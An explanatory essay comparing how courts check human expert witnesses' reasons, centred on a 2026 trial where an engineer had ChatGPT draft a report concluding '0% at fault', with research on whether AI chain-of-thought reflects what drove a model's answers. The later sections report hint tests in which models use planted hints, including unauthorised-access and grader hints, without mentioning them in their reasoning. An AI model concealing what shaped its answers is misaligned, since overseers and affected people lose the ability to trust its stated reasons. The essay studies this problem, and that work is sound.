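# Checking Stated Reasons: AI Chain of Thought Compared with Human Expert Testimony

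## What it means to check a stated reason

Professionals whose opinions others must act on, such as a physician or an engineer in a courtroom, usually give reasons for them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do the same. A stated reason is what a person or model offers in support of a conclusion, and it need not be what produced the conclusion. An engineer can settle on an answer for one reason and write down another, and a model can print a page of working that had little influence on its answer. A rationalisation is a justification made up after the conclusion was reached by another route, and it can read exactly like the reasoning that produced the conclusion. Courts have had centuries to work out how to check the reasons of human experts, while researchers have had only a few years to do so for language models and use different tools.

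### The Watson Grinding trial

A trial in Houston in the summer of 2026 centred on a document that a human expert had signed but a language model had mostly written. The case arose from an explosion at the Watson Grinding and Manufacturing plant on 24 January 2020, when an employee switched on a light and ignited propylene gas that had leaked overnight. The blast killed two employees and a neighbour and destroyed about 200 homes. Watson went bankrupt. More than 2,600 plaintiffs sued, and the main remaining defendant was 3M, the industrial conglomerate responsible for servicing the plant's gas detection system. *Fourth Bellwether Trial in Watson Grinding Explosion MDL Against 3M Begins* (Casady, 2026) sets out the two positions as jurors first heard them in July. The plaintiffs blamed both Watson and 3M, while 3M blamed only Watson, whose managers had failed to make sure that staff shut the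 gas valves at night.

3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer at Knighthawk Engineering, to say whether its servicing met the standard of care, the skill and caution the law expects of a competent professional. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*, whose author also works as an expert witness, reports that he charged $475 an hour and $90,000 in total for a 30-page report. Swift (2026), a computer scientist, recounts in *AI prompts in discovery* that on 10 June Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" in 3M's defence and to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". ChatGPT returned a draft seventeen minutes later. Its first sentence described a neutral task, to evaluate whether 3M had met the applicable standard of care, but further down the same page it concluded that 3M bore "0% technical causative responsibility".

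The request came to light during Autenrieth's deposition, the questioning of a witness under oath before trial. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that a five-page exhibit called a "citation overlay" read like machine-written text. The lawyers paused the deposition for three hours while Autenrieth gathered his ChatGPT logs, which ran to some 350 pages. Koebler (2026) published the prompts in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, drawing on the transcripts and discovery records (the papers that each side must give the other before trial). Plagiarism Today adds that in one exchange Autenrieth uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

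3M tried to disqualify its own expert, Autenrieth, which Plagiarism Today takes as a sign that the company had not known how he was working. The plaintiffs, who had already played the jury a clip of the deposition, then called him to the stand. The trade outlet Irish Legal News reported that he stood by his credentials but admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report. It puts the share at 85 to 90 per cent, while CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* attributes a figure of more than 80 per cent to the plaintiffs. In August the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and put 3M's share of the responsibility at 30 per cent, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a release from the plaintiffs' lead law firm. 3M still denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

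### True, sound and faithful

The prompts damaged 3M's defence, but they are no evidence about who caused the explosion. That depends on valves, wiring and service visits, and Houston juries have disagreed about it. In November 2025 a jury found 3M 49 per cent responsible, as The Texas Lawbook reported. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reports that another jury unanimously cleared the company on 7 May 2026 after less than five hours. That jury had never seen Autenrieth's report, and it reached the same conclusion about five weeks before he typed "0% at fault".

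Whether the argument is sound is a separate question. An argument is sound when its premises are true and support its conclusion, and a reader can check that without knowing who wrote it or why. In Houston, much of the argument was about three years of service invoices. 3M's lawyer, Zandra Foley, showed jurors many pages on which technicians had noted that the detectors were not communicating properly with the plant's control computer, and said that Watson had done nothing about it. Rob Kwok, for the plaintiffs, said the notes were unclear "at best" about whether anything still needed to be done. Jurors have to read the invoices to judge which interpretation they support, because the chat logs don't help with that question.

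They do help with the last question, whether the account faithfully reports what produced the conclusion. The report fails here because it presents the finding of no fault as the outcome of an evaluation, when that finding was already in the request. Autenrieth may have studied the records, decided that 3M was blameless, and only then asked for a draft, though the question about the photographs makes this harder to believe. In that case the conclusion was honestly his, but the reasoning was still a justification that ChatGPT had composed to fit it. The order of events has mattered to judges too. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes a New York product liability case in which the court allowed testimony from an expert who had finished his report first and consulted ChatGPT only to confirm it.

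A sound argument gives good grounds for believing its conclusion, so soundness and truth are connected. Faithfulness is independent of both. Suppose an engineer condemns a balcony because its owner once left his bill unpaid. He writes in his report that the beams can carry 400 kilograms, that a party of eight weighs more than that, and that the owner should therefore close the balcony. If the figures are right, the argument is sound, but it is not faithful because it had nothing to do with his decision. A second engineer condemns the same balcony and writes that she did so because it is green and the last green balcony she inspected fell down. Her account is faithful because that was her actual reasoning, but the argument is worthless.

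### When an outsider needs faithfulness

An outsider here is someone who must judge a conclusion without the expert's training or the developer's access to the model. Jurors, opposing parties, regulators, patients and journalists are all outsiders, but their powers differ a good deal. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Houston could demand 350 pages of logs from a reluctant witness, while a patient has no way to demand a physician's private thoughts.

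For some purposes an outsider can ignore faithfulness. A guest deciding whether to step onto the balcony needs the beam figures and the arithmetic, and the engineer's grudge is irrelevant. The same is true of a mathematical proof, or anything else that the outsider or someone they trust can check line by line. Such a check can expose a bad argument without any inquiry into motive. Swift describes a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for around $440,000. Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney found that it cited papers that do not exist. Deloitte repaid its final instalment and disclosed in a revised version that it had used an OpenAI model in the drafting. No outsider has seen the prompts, but Rudge could show that the citations were false without them.

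The guest's position changes when there is another balcony. The first engineer's report implies that he condemns balconies whose load exceeds their capacity, but he actually condemns those whose owners have unpaid bills. Anyone who relies on the report to predict his next verdict will therefore predict wrongly, and will miss the danger when the owner of an unsafe balcony pays on time. Hidden bias has the same structure. A lender's model might refuse an applicant because of their postcode but cite their low income, which is true and a good ground for refusal. Nothing looks wrong until an applicant with the same income and a better address gets the loan. Regulators care more about the run of decisions than about any one of them, so they have a stronger interest in faithfulness than a person with a single decision to make.

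Faithfulness also matters when outsiders cannot check the argument. Jurors who have never wired a gas detector trust an engineer's report partly because a qualified person looked at the evidence and was convinced by it. If the engineer started from the conclusion, the evidence did not do the convincing, and the jurors are left with arguments they are poorly placed to assess. Checking each sentence is not always enough either. Outside mathematics, true premises usually make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and an omitted fact can undo their support. A writer ordered to reach zero per cent has a strong incentive to quote only the invoices that blame Watson. Every sentence would pass a check, but an outsider who knew about the orders would look for the missing invoices.

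### Two kinds of reason-giver

An ordinary witness tells a court what he or she saw or heard. An expert witness may also give an opinion, because training or experience lets the expert interpret facts that jurors could not interpret alone. In American federal courts, the opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case; Texas has a similar rule. A hired expert in federal court must also submit a written report that gives every opinion and "the basis and reasons" for it. Although one side chooses and pays the expert, the expert owes the court an honest view. JD Supra's *New Question for Expert Witness* explains that the expert does not have to write every word of the report, but courts look for one who "substantially participated" in preparing it. Courts seldom throw out a whole opinion over ghostwriting, though most let the other side question the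 expert about it. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as another ghostwriter, and Autenrieth's case is not the only one to raise the question. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a Utah case in which it also came out at a deposition that an expert had generated his report with ChatGPT, without the knowledge of the plaintiff who hired him.

A language model gives reasons by a different process. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Researchers found that models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps first, and developers now train models to do this at length before they answer. This intermediate text is called the model's chain of thought,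 or reasoning trace. The model then writes its final answer, and the explanation it gives there may not match the trace.

A trace can be informative and still mislead. Suppose a model is given a question *q* and writes a trace *r*, then an answer *a*. It generates the trace with probability P(*r* | *q*), the probability of that trace given the question. It then generates the answer with probability P(*a* | *q*, *r*), the probability of that answer given both the question and the trace. Because *r* appears in the second expression, the written steps can change the answer. But *q* appears there too, so something in the question can also influence the answer directly without being mentioned in the trace. A phrase like "0% at fault" could well do this. The model also performs billions of arithmetic operations for every token, and the trace does not record them, much as an engineer's report does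 not record the activity of the engineer's brain. Experiments are needed to show whether traces leave out what matters in practice.

### Four properties that make a reason checkable

Faithfulness is the property outsiders most often want and can least often observe. The prompts in Houston were unusual because they allowed a direct comparison between the account and a record of how it was produced. Outsiders usually have to rely on three other properties, each of which either helps expose an unfaithful account or discourages giving one.

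Openness to questioning means that someone other than the author can ask further questions and get answers the author did not prepare. Autenrieth had to answer under oath about his own prompt. A model cannot take an oath, but anyone who can run it can give it the same case again with one fact changed. For example, a lawyer could have given ChatGPT the same records and asked it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If it had produced an equally confident report, jurors would have learned how little the first report depended on the records.

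Liability means that someone is penalized for a false or careless reason. Autenrieth put his professional standing at risk, and Plagiarism Today expects that such a story will often end an expert witness's career. ChatGPT had no fee or licence to lose. When a model supplies the reasons, any penalty has to fall on a person or a firm. Often that will be the sponsor, who presents the model's output as evidence or advice and answers for it, as Autenrieth did in Houston.

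Access means the outsider can obtain the records that show how the conclusion came about. The plaintiffs got theirs through discovery. In May a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an expert to produce AI prompts, but by June the district court had put that order on hold until it could resolve an objection, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). A later ruling, reported in December by Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), also favoured disclosure. In that case a district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to pick documents for her review were part of the basis for her opinions. Swift points out that Autenrieth's brief existed in writing only because its reader was a machine. A human assistant could have taken the same hint in conversation, leaving nothing to disclose.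 Swift also doubts that such candour will last, since experts can learn to ask a model for five framings of a case and pick the one that suits the client. An opposing lawyer could then read the complete log without finding the reason for the choice.

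## The two rival arguments, premise by premise

Questioning, liability and access matter so much because outsiders usually can't judge an expert's reasons for themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, described a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and may not even understand it. He concluded that such a person can still believe the claim rationally if they have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. Deferring in this way means giving up some independence, but Hardwig held that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because someone who insists on working out relativity physics alone will end up with cruder beliefs than someone who defers.

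Hardwig also thought a layperson's questions could settle little. An expert under cross-examination may concede a point, but only the expert and other experts can tell whether it matters. He allowed one important exception, which is that a layperson may refuse to defer because the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such accusations matter less among fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. Laypeople can't, so they have to ask where the opinion came from, which is a question about faithfulness.

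Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that laypeople need not trust blindly, even when they have to choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

### What a model offers a novice

A model can supply any number of arguments, which makes them harder for a novice to use. Novices usually cannot judge technical premises, but they can notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first expert probably knows more. Goldman calls this "dialectical superiority". He already distrusted quick, smooth answers as a sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, for either side, so its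 ability to reply is weak evidence of expertise.

Agreement is weak evidence when one party copies another, and Goldman uses probabilities to show why. Let *H* be the claim that a bridge is unsafe, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that a first and a second engineer condemn it. The weight of the first engineer's opinion is P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*), the chance that she condemns an unsafe bridge divided by the chance that she condemns a safe one. If those chances are 90 and 10 per cent, the ratio is 9. To include the second engineer's opinion, a novice multiplies this ratio by P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*). If the second engineer is equally reliable and inspected the bridge independently, the second ratio is also 9 and the product is 81. If he repeats whatever she says, both of his chances are 100 per cent, so the second ratio is 1 and the product stays at 9.

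A hundred copies of one model are much closer to the second case. Their answers can differ because the software picks tokens partly at random, so repeating a question may expose a fluke. But agreement among the copies doesn't protect against an error they all share. Human experts are not fully independent either. Goldman points out that people in the same field often take their views from the same leading figures.

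A model has no professional licence. It may have passed the same examinations as an engineer, but the pass may mean less, because examiners assume that a human candidate's competence extends to material the examination didn't cover. A model also has no fee to protect, but interests still matter, because its developer has customers to please and the person writing the prompt may have a client. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

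Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check the prediction. Jurors can rarely look up how often a witness has been right. An evaluator can run a model on thousands of settled cases and count its errors, so some people would test methods and set stated reasons aside. The count is useful only if the version tested is the version in use.

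### The argument for the human expert

The case for preferring a human expert's reasons has four premises:

1. Opponents can choose the questions that an expert must answer.
2. Such questioning exposes bad reasons.
3. False or careless statements cost the expert something.
4. A model lacks these features, and its trace may be unfaithful.

If all the premises hold, outsiders who cannot follow an expert's argument still have some reason to trust it, because it has survived hostile questions and the expert had something to lose.

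However, compulsory questioning is rare outside legal proceedings. The power belongs mainly to litigants, and it is most useful to those who can pay for a lawyer who knows what to ask.

It is also doubtful how much cross-examination exposes. Hardwig's objection applies directly to jurors, who lack the training to judge whether a concession was damaging. A defender of cross-examination can answer that the opposing side often has its own expert, who suggests questions and explains the replies. That helps more against unsound arguments than against unfaithful ones, because a sincere witness who is wrong about why they reached a conclusion will give the same wrong answer under oath. The questions in Houston worked because they led to the chat logs, which showed where the finding of no fault had come from.

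Experts vouch for the opinions they sign, but they are held liable only if someone shows that an opinion was false or careless, which is hard when competent engineers could disagree. Experts also have an opposing incentive. Goldman describes a witness whom defendants regularly hire in certain kinds of civil suit, and whose reputation with future clients depends on giving strong testimony in the present case.

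The premise about models is too broad, since anyone with access can question a model and a sponsor can be penalized. Its claim about traces is also disputed. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that some well-known experiments on chain of thought (CoT) test the wrong thing. They check whether a model's answer depends on anything besides its trace, but it can do so even when the trace accurately reports how the model reached the answer.

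The essay illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A psychologist asks you which language people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control in time to finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you say "French", you contradict the reasoning you were made to speak, and the psychologist records you as unfaithful. Researchers do something similar when they insert errors into a model's trace and check whether the answer changes to match.

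The essay argues that much of the useful work on hard problems has to pass through the written steps. It also notes that people leave factors out of their explanations, and argues that unfaithful traces are likely mainly where training rewards a model for concealing its reasoning. These are good reasons to read traces rather than dismiss them, but they are less reassuring about omissions, because knowing that human lenders also leave factors out doesn't help an applicant who was refused a loan because of a postcode.

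### The argument for the model

The rival case also has four premises:

1. Experts also misreport what drove their judgments.
2. Anyone with access can rerun a model with one fact changed, and so test its reasons as well as dispute them.
3. Software can keep a full record of the model's inputs and outputs.
4. Outsiders can use these tests and records.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, made a similar argument about algorithms that screen people for jobs, college places or bail. Proving discrimination often requires establishing why someone made a decision, and people may lie about that or not know. A manager who says the successful applicants seemed like "good workers" could mean almost anything. With an algorithm, an investigator can change the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes.

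*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) adopts an account of causal explanation in which one thing explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. If weak references explain a rejection, the same application with better references should have a better chance. A stated reason therefore implies a prediction that can be checked by rerunning the decision with only that factor changed, as in a controlled experiment.

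No one can rerun a hiring manager's decision, because the manager will remember the first application. The closest equivalent that Kleinberg and colleagues describe is an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. The CVs were identical except for the names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. This is good evidence about employers in general, but it cannot show why a particular employer rejected a particular person, which courts may require. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the US Supreme Court upheld a death sentence that had been challenged with statistics about race, because it wanted proof of discrimination in the individual case.

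Human misreporting does not by itself favour the model, since both accounts could be unreliable. An objector can also say that experts differ from hiring managers, because an engineer who follows a published load formula has less room for a hidden motive. Someone who has given a reason in public may also feel bound to act on it next time, so stating the reason helps make it an accurate guide to later decisions.

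The rerun test has a more serious weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues were writing about algorithms that turn an applicant's characteristics into a score, whereas a language model reads free text. An investigator can delete the applicant's sex from a file, but the name of a school or sports club may still reveal it, and removing those details changes much else in the file. The investigator also has to guess which fact to change, because a test for sex discrimination will not find a bias against certain postcodes.

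Full records exist only if someone keeps them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and to make it all available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. A complete log of inputs and outputs may also fail to show what went wrong. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle, and the control software pushed the aircraft's nose down. A log would show the software responding to the reading it received, but the mistake lay in the design, which relied heavily on one sensor.

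The premise that outsiders can use all this is the easiest of the four to challenge. A developer can refuse access or retire the version that made the decision. Jurors who do get access will need someone to design the tests and interpret the results, so they will still depend on experts, as Hardwig described. According to Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, courts also want an account of how a decision was reached, which test results do not provide. When a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, for example, a court asks how she reached it and compares her conduct with what a doctor ought to have done. Reed and colleagues doubted that AI could supply such accounts. Language models now write them on request, so the question is now whether anyone should believe them.

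### The dispute over a double standard

Philosophers have argued over whether it is fair to ask more of machines than of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspected that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge explains a sentence by citing the considerations that counted and their weight, and no one demands an account of the judge's brain. If that is enough for judges, they argued, comparable reasons should generally be enough for software. They would demand more transparency when the stakes are higher, whether a person or a machine decides. Psychologists offer a similar explanation. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues blame the uneven demands on a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

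Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that people are as opaque as machines, but denies that this makes equal treatment reasonable. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same from person to person and change slowly, so their failures are fairly predictable. AI systems change fast and differ from one another, and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Günther and Kasirzadeh also hold machines to a higher standard, because people can inspect and alter an algorithm far more easily than a brain, and because they are more responsible for what they design than for what other people decide.

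Hill's objection is strong when a system is new, but it weakens as people learn how the system fails. The argument from responsibility does not weaken with experience, because designers keep their control.

Zerilli and colleagues also consider whether machines need closer scrutiny because no one can punish them. They think not, since penalties exist to correct bad motives and a machine has none. This overlooks other people's interests, which can enter through the prompt. In the Houston report, ChatGPT had nothing to gain from a verdict for 3M, but the prompt brought the client's interest into the draft.

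### One bridge report from two sources

Suppose a town wants to know whether an old bridge can stay open to lorries. An engineer reports that it can, because corrosion has removed less than a tenth of the steel in the main girders and the remaining steel can carry the load. A model given the same measurements produces an identical report. A man who lives beside the bridge reads both.

The two reports are equally sound, so if the resident pays another engineer to check the figures, one check will cover both. Any difference between the reports has to come from something outside the text.

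He can ask the engineer at a public meeting what she saw on site and who is paying her. The model had only what somebody typed in, so he would have to ask that person about the site. If the engineer never visited the bridge, he can complain to her licensing body. She knew this when she signed, which gives him some reason to think she took care. A sponsor would have to answer any complaint about the model.

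With the model, he can enter the measurements again but say that half the steel has gone. If the report still concludes that the bridge can stay open, that conclusion did not depend on the stated reason. He can then restore the figures and change only the client, from a haulage firm to a residents' association. He can repeat each test a hundred times in fresh sessions, so that earlier runs don't influence the result.

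He could ask the engineer the same hypothetical questions, but he would learn what she thinks she would have concluded, and she has an interest in keeping her answers consistent with her report. He can rerun the model with the altered facts and see what it does.

The resident may have none of these opportunities if there is no public meeting and the town refuses to name the model or release the prompt. The engineer's signature is still worth something to him, because knowing that somebody else might hold her to it could have made her careful. The possibility of a rerun doesn't make the model careful, though it can make a sponsor careful if, and only if, the sponsor stands to lose from a bad result.

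## Whether a model's written reasoning matches what produced its answer

When the bridge resident swaps the haulage firm for a residents' association, he has to guess which influence to look for. Researchers can instead plant an influence themselves. In a hint test, they add a clue to a question, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In some of their prompts, a supposed expert suggested an answer. They found that these suggestions swayed the models, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

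### The hint test step by step

Several later studies follow the version that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering: Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The questions were multiple choice, and the hints were of six kinds:

- an expert's opinion, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A
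- a claim that the model itself chose A in an earlier conversation
- a visual pattern that singles out one option
- metadata, meaning a tag that looks like part of the question's file and contains the answer
- a glimpse of how the automatic grader will mark the question
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer and may decide whether to use it

The model answers each question twice, once without the hint and once with it. A pair of answers counts only if the model switched from another option to the hinted one when the hint was added, because otherwise there is no sign that the hint made a difference. The score is the share of these pairs in which the trace mentions the hint. The average score was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, it was 41 per cent for Claude and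 19 per cent for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Some answers would have changed even without the hint, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and 200 answers switch to the hinted option. If 51 of those 200 traces mention the hint, the raw score is 51/200, or 25.5 per cent. If another 60 answers switch to one of the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, random switching accounts for about 30 switches to each, and presumably for about 30 to the hinted option as well. That leaves 170 switches attributable to the hint, so the corrected score is 51/170, or 30 per cent. In general, if *m* traces mention the hint, *s* answers switch to the hinted option and *r* switch to some other option, the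 corrected score for questions with *k* options is *m* / (*s* − *r*/(*k* − 2)).

Chen and colleagues corrected for chance on the same assumption, that a random switch is equally likely to land on any option. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disputes this because a model that has already ruled out two options will waver between the other two. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions with no hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. Had a hint pointed to the right answer in the second run, the model would have appeared to use it without mentioning it in all 16 cases. In the example above, if chance really accounted for 80 of the 200 switches, the same 51 mentions would give a score of 42.5 per cent.

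The correction can therefore be too small, and the published averages too low. The averages are also out of date, because both models are from early 2025 and their developers have since replaced them.

### What counts as a mention

In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Mention rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. Model size explained little of the difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the version of R1 he accessed online may have changed, and his method for identifying mentions was more lenient.

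The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4 per cent. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the traces in which the search had found nothing, the rate rose to 82.6 per cent. It was 69.7 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The gap between the panel method and Claude's verdicts varied widely with the kind of hint. Young left out visual patterns, which add no words for a search to find.

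| Kind of hint | Cases | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the expert's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5 per cent of traces, hardly better than chance. If one method classified 97.3 per cent of traces as yes and the other 53.9 per cent, independently of each other, they would agree on about 53.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

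In 883 of these traces, the panel method found a mention of the hint but Claude found no dependence on it. The reverse happened only twice. The two methods would typically disagree on a trace that notes the professor's view, works through the question at length and arrives at the professor's answer. Such a trace mentions the hint, but a reader could easily conclude that the answer came from the reasoning.

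The right standard depends on what the reader can do next. If a lending model's trace includes a passing reference to the applicant's postcode, a regulator who can rerun the model knows which fact to change, but an applicant who has only the trace needs an explicit statement that the postcode counted against her. The choice of standard also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest score of the 12 under the panel method and the seventh highest under Claude's, so a hospital that wants faithful traces might buy it or reject it depending on the method used. Neither method is definitive. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, while one of the models typically wrote nearly four times as much.

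All these scores concern the trace, but many readers see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of its answers contained any of the words. The search was crude, since the words included "consistent" and "source", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Even so, the gap is too wide for a few stray words to explain, and somebody who reads only the answer is likely to miss most of what they could have learned from the trace.

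Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logical puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in its traces 94.6 per cent of the time but a helpful one less than 2 per cent of the time. Helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when given one. The model probably comments on a misleading hint because it conflicts with the working, whereas a correct hint agrees with the working and can go unmentioned. Traces may therefore omit influences that point towards a plausible answer, which are the hardest to spot by other means.

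### Removing and corrupting the trace

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning traces of Claude models, cutting some short, inserting mistakes in others and rewording others. If a model gives the same answer without the reasoning, it did not need the reasoning to reach that answer. The written steps can at least influence the answer if it changes to fit an inserted mistake. They found that the trace's influence varied substantially between tasks.

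Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar tests on five small models and four kinds of question with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the trace with three dots changed no more than a fifth of the answers. Replacing it with a misleading argument often changed more. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, the misleading argument changed more than half of every model's answers, although written reasoning had improved accuracy least on this task.

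A single test can therefore mislead in either direction. A model may follow a corrupted trace even though it didn't need its original one, or ignore a corrupted trace because it already knew the answer, like the person in nostalgebraist's thought experiment who still answers "French". Removing the trace is the better test of whether the model needed its reasoning, but it reveals little about whether the model used the reasoning when it was there.

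### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for the answer before the model has written any reasoning. As it processes text, a model computes a long list of numbers at each token, which researchers call its internal state. Cox and colleagues recorded the state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning begins. For each task they took 500 questions, averaged the states that came before a final "yes", averaged those that came before a final "no", and subtracted:

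*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of possible states. The researchers scored 500 new questions by how closely each state lined up with *w*. To check whether high scores went with a final "yes", they measured the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

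For anachronisms and questions about acceptable social behaviour, the figures were above 0.98 for all five models, meaning the final answer was almost completely predictable before the first word of reasoning. For logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the figures fell to between 0.69 and 0.88. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, got 65 per cent of the deduction questions right without written steps and 90 per cent with them. The model apparently did much of the work on those questions while it was writing.

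Even when an answer is predictable, the reasoning may still have helped produce it, since someone with a correct hunch can still work through the problem and confirm it. Cox and colleagues therefore tried to push the model towards the opposite answer by adding a multiple of *w* to its internal states, or subtracting one, while it was writing. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions. After one such push, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its new answer on that. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

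An outsider could catch both kinds of error by checking the argument, but a sound argument for a correct answer reached early would also pass.

The experiment showed that the direction *w* affects the answer at some point, but because the researchers kept pushing throughout the writing, it did not show that the state at the colon had already settled the answer. The five models were also small and had no special training in long reasoning. When the researchers pushed a reasoning model in the same way, its answers seldom changed. Still, there is some evidence that larger traces have the same problem. Young cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used similar measurements and found that a model's answer is often fixed early and that the reasoning it produces afterward no longer affects it.

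### Tasks that need written steps

The best reply to these results comes from METR, which argues that the tests used hints that were too easy. A model that reads "the answer is A" has nothing to work out, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. METR proposes treating the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks it cannot do without one, and asking whether the trace is informative on those tasks.

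Whether a model needs its written reasoning matters because it produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A long calculation in which every step depends on the previous one may not fit into one pass. If it doesn't, the model has to write the intermediate results into the text, where later passes can use them. When the model can get the answer straight from the question, P(*a* | *q*, *r*) may hardly depend on the trace *r*. Otherwise, the trace has to carry information that the answer depends on, and a reader has a fair chance of seeing it there.

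To test this, METR assembled 199 hard maths problems with whole-number answers, so that guessing would not work, and kept only those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues to each problem. Some clues gave the answer, while another required the model to count the 54 characters in a line of dummy Latin and add 4,002. METR also asked each model to solve the clues immediately, without written steps. If the model was right at most 1 per cent of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning. Without written steps, every model could solve the three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier test.

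Among 21,272 runs with clues that needed a trace, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly failed to show how the model got its answer. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem honestly.

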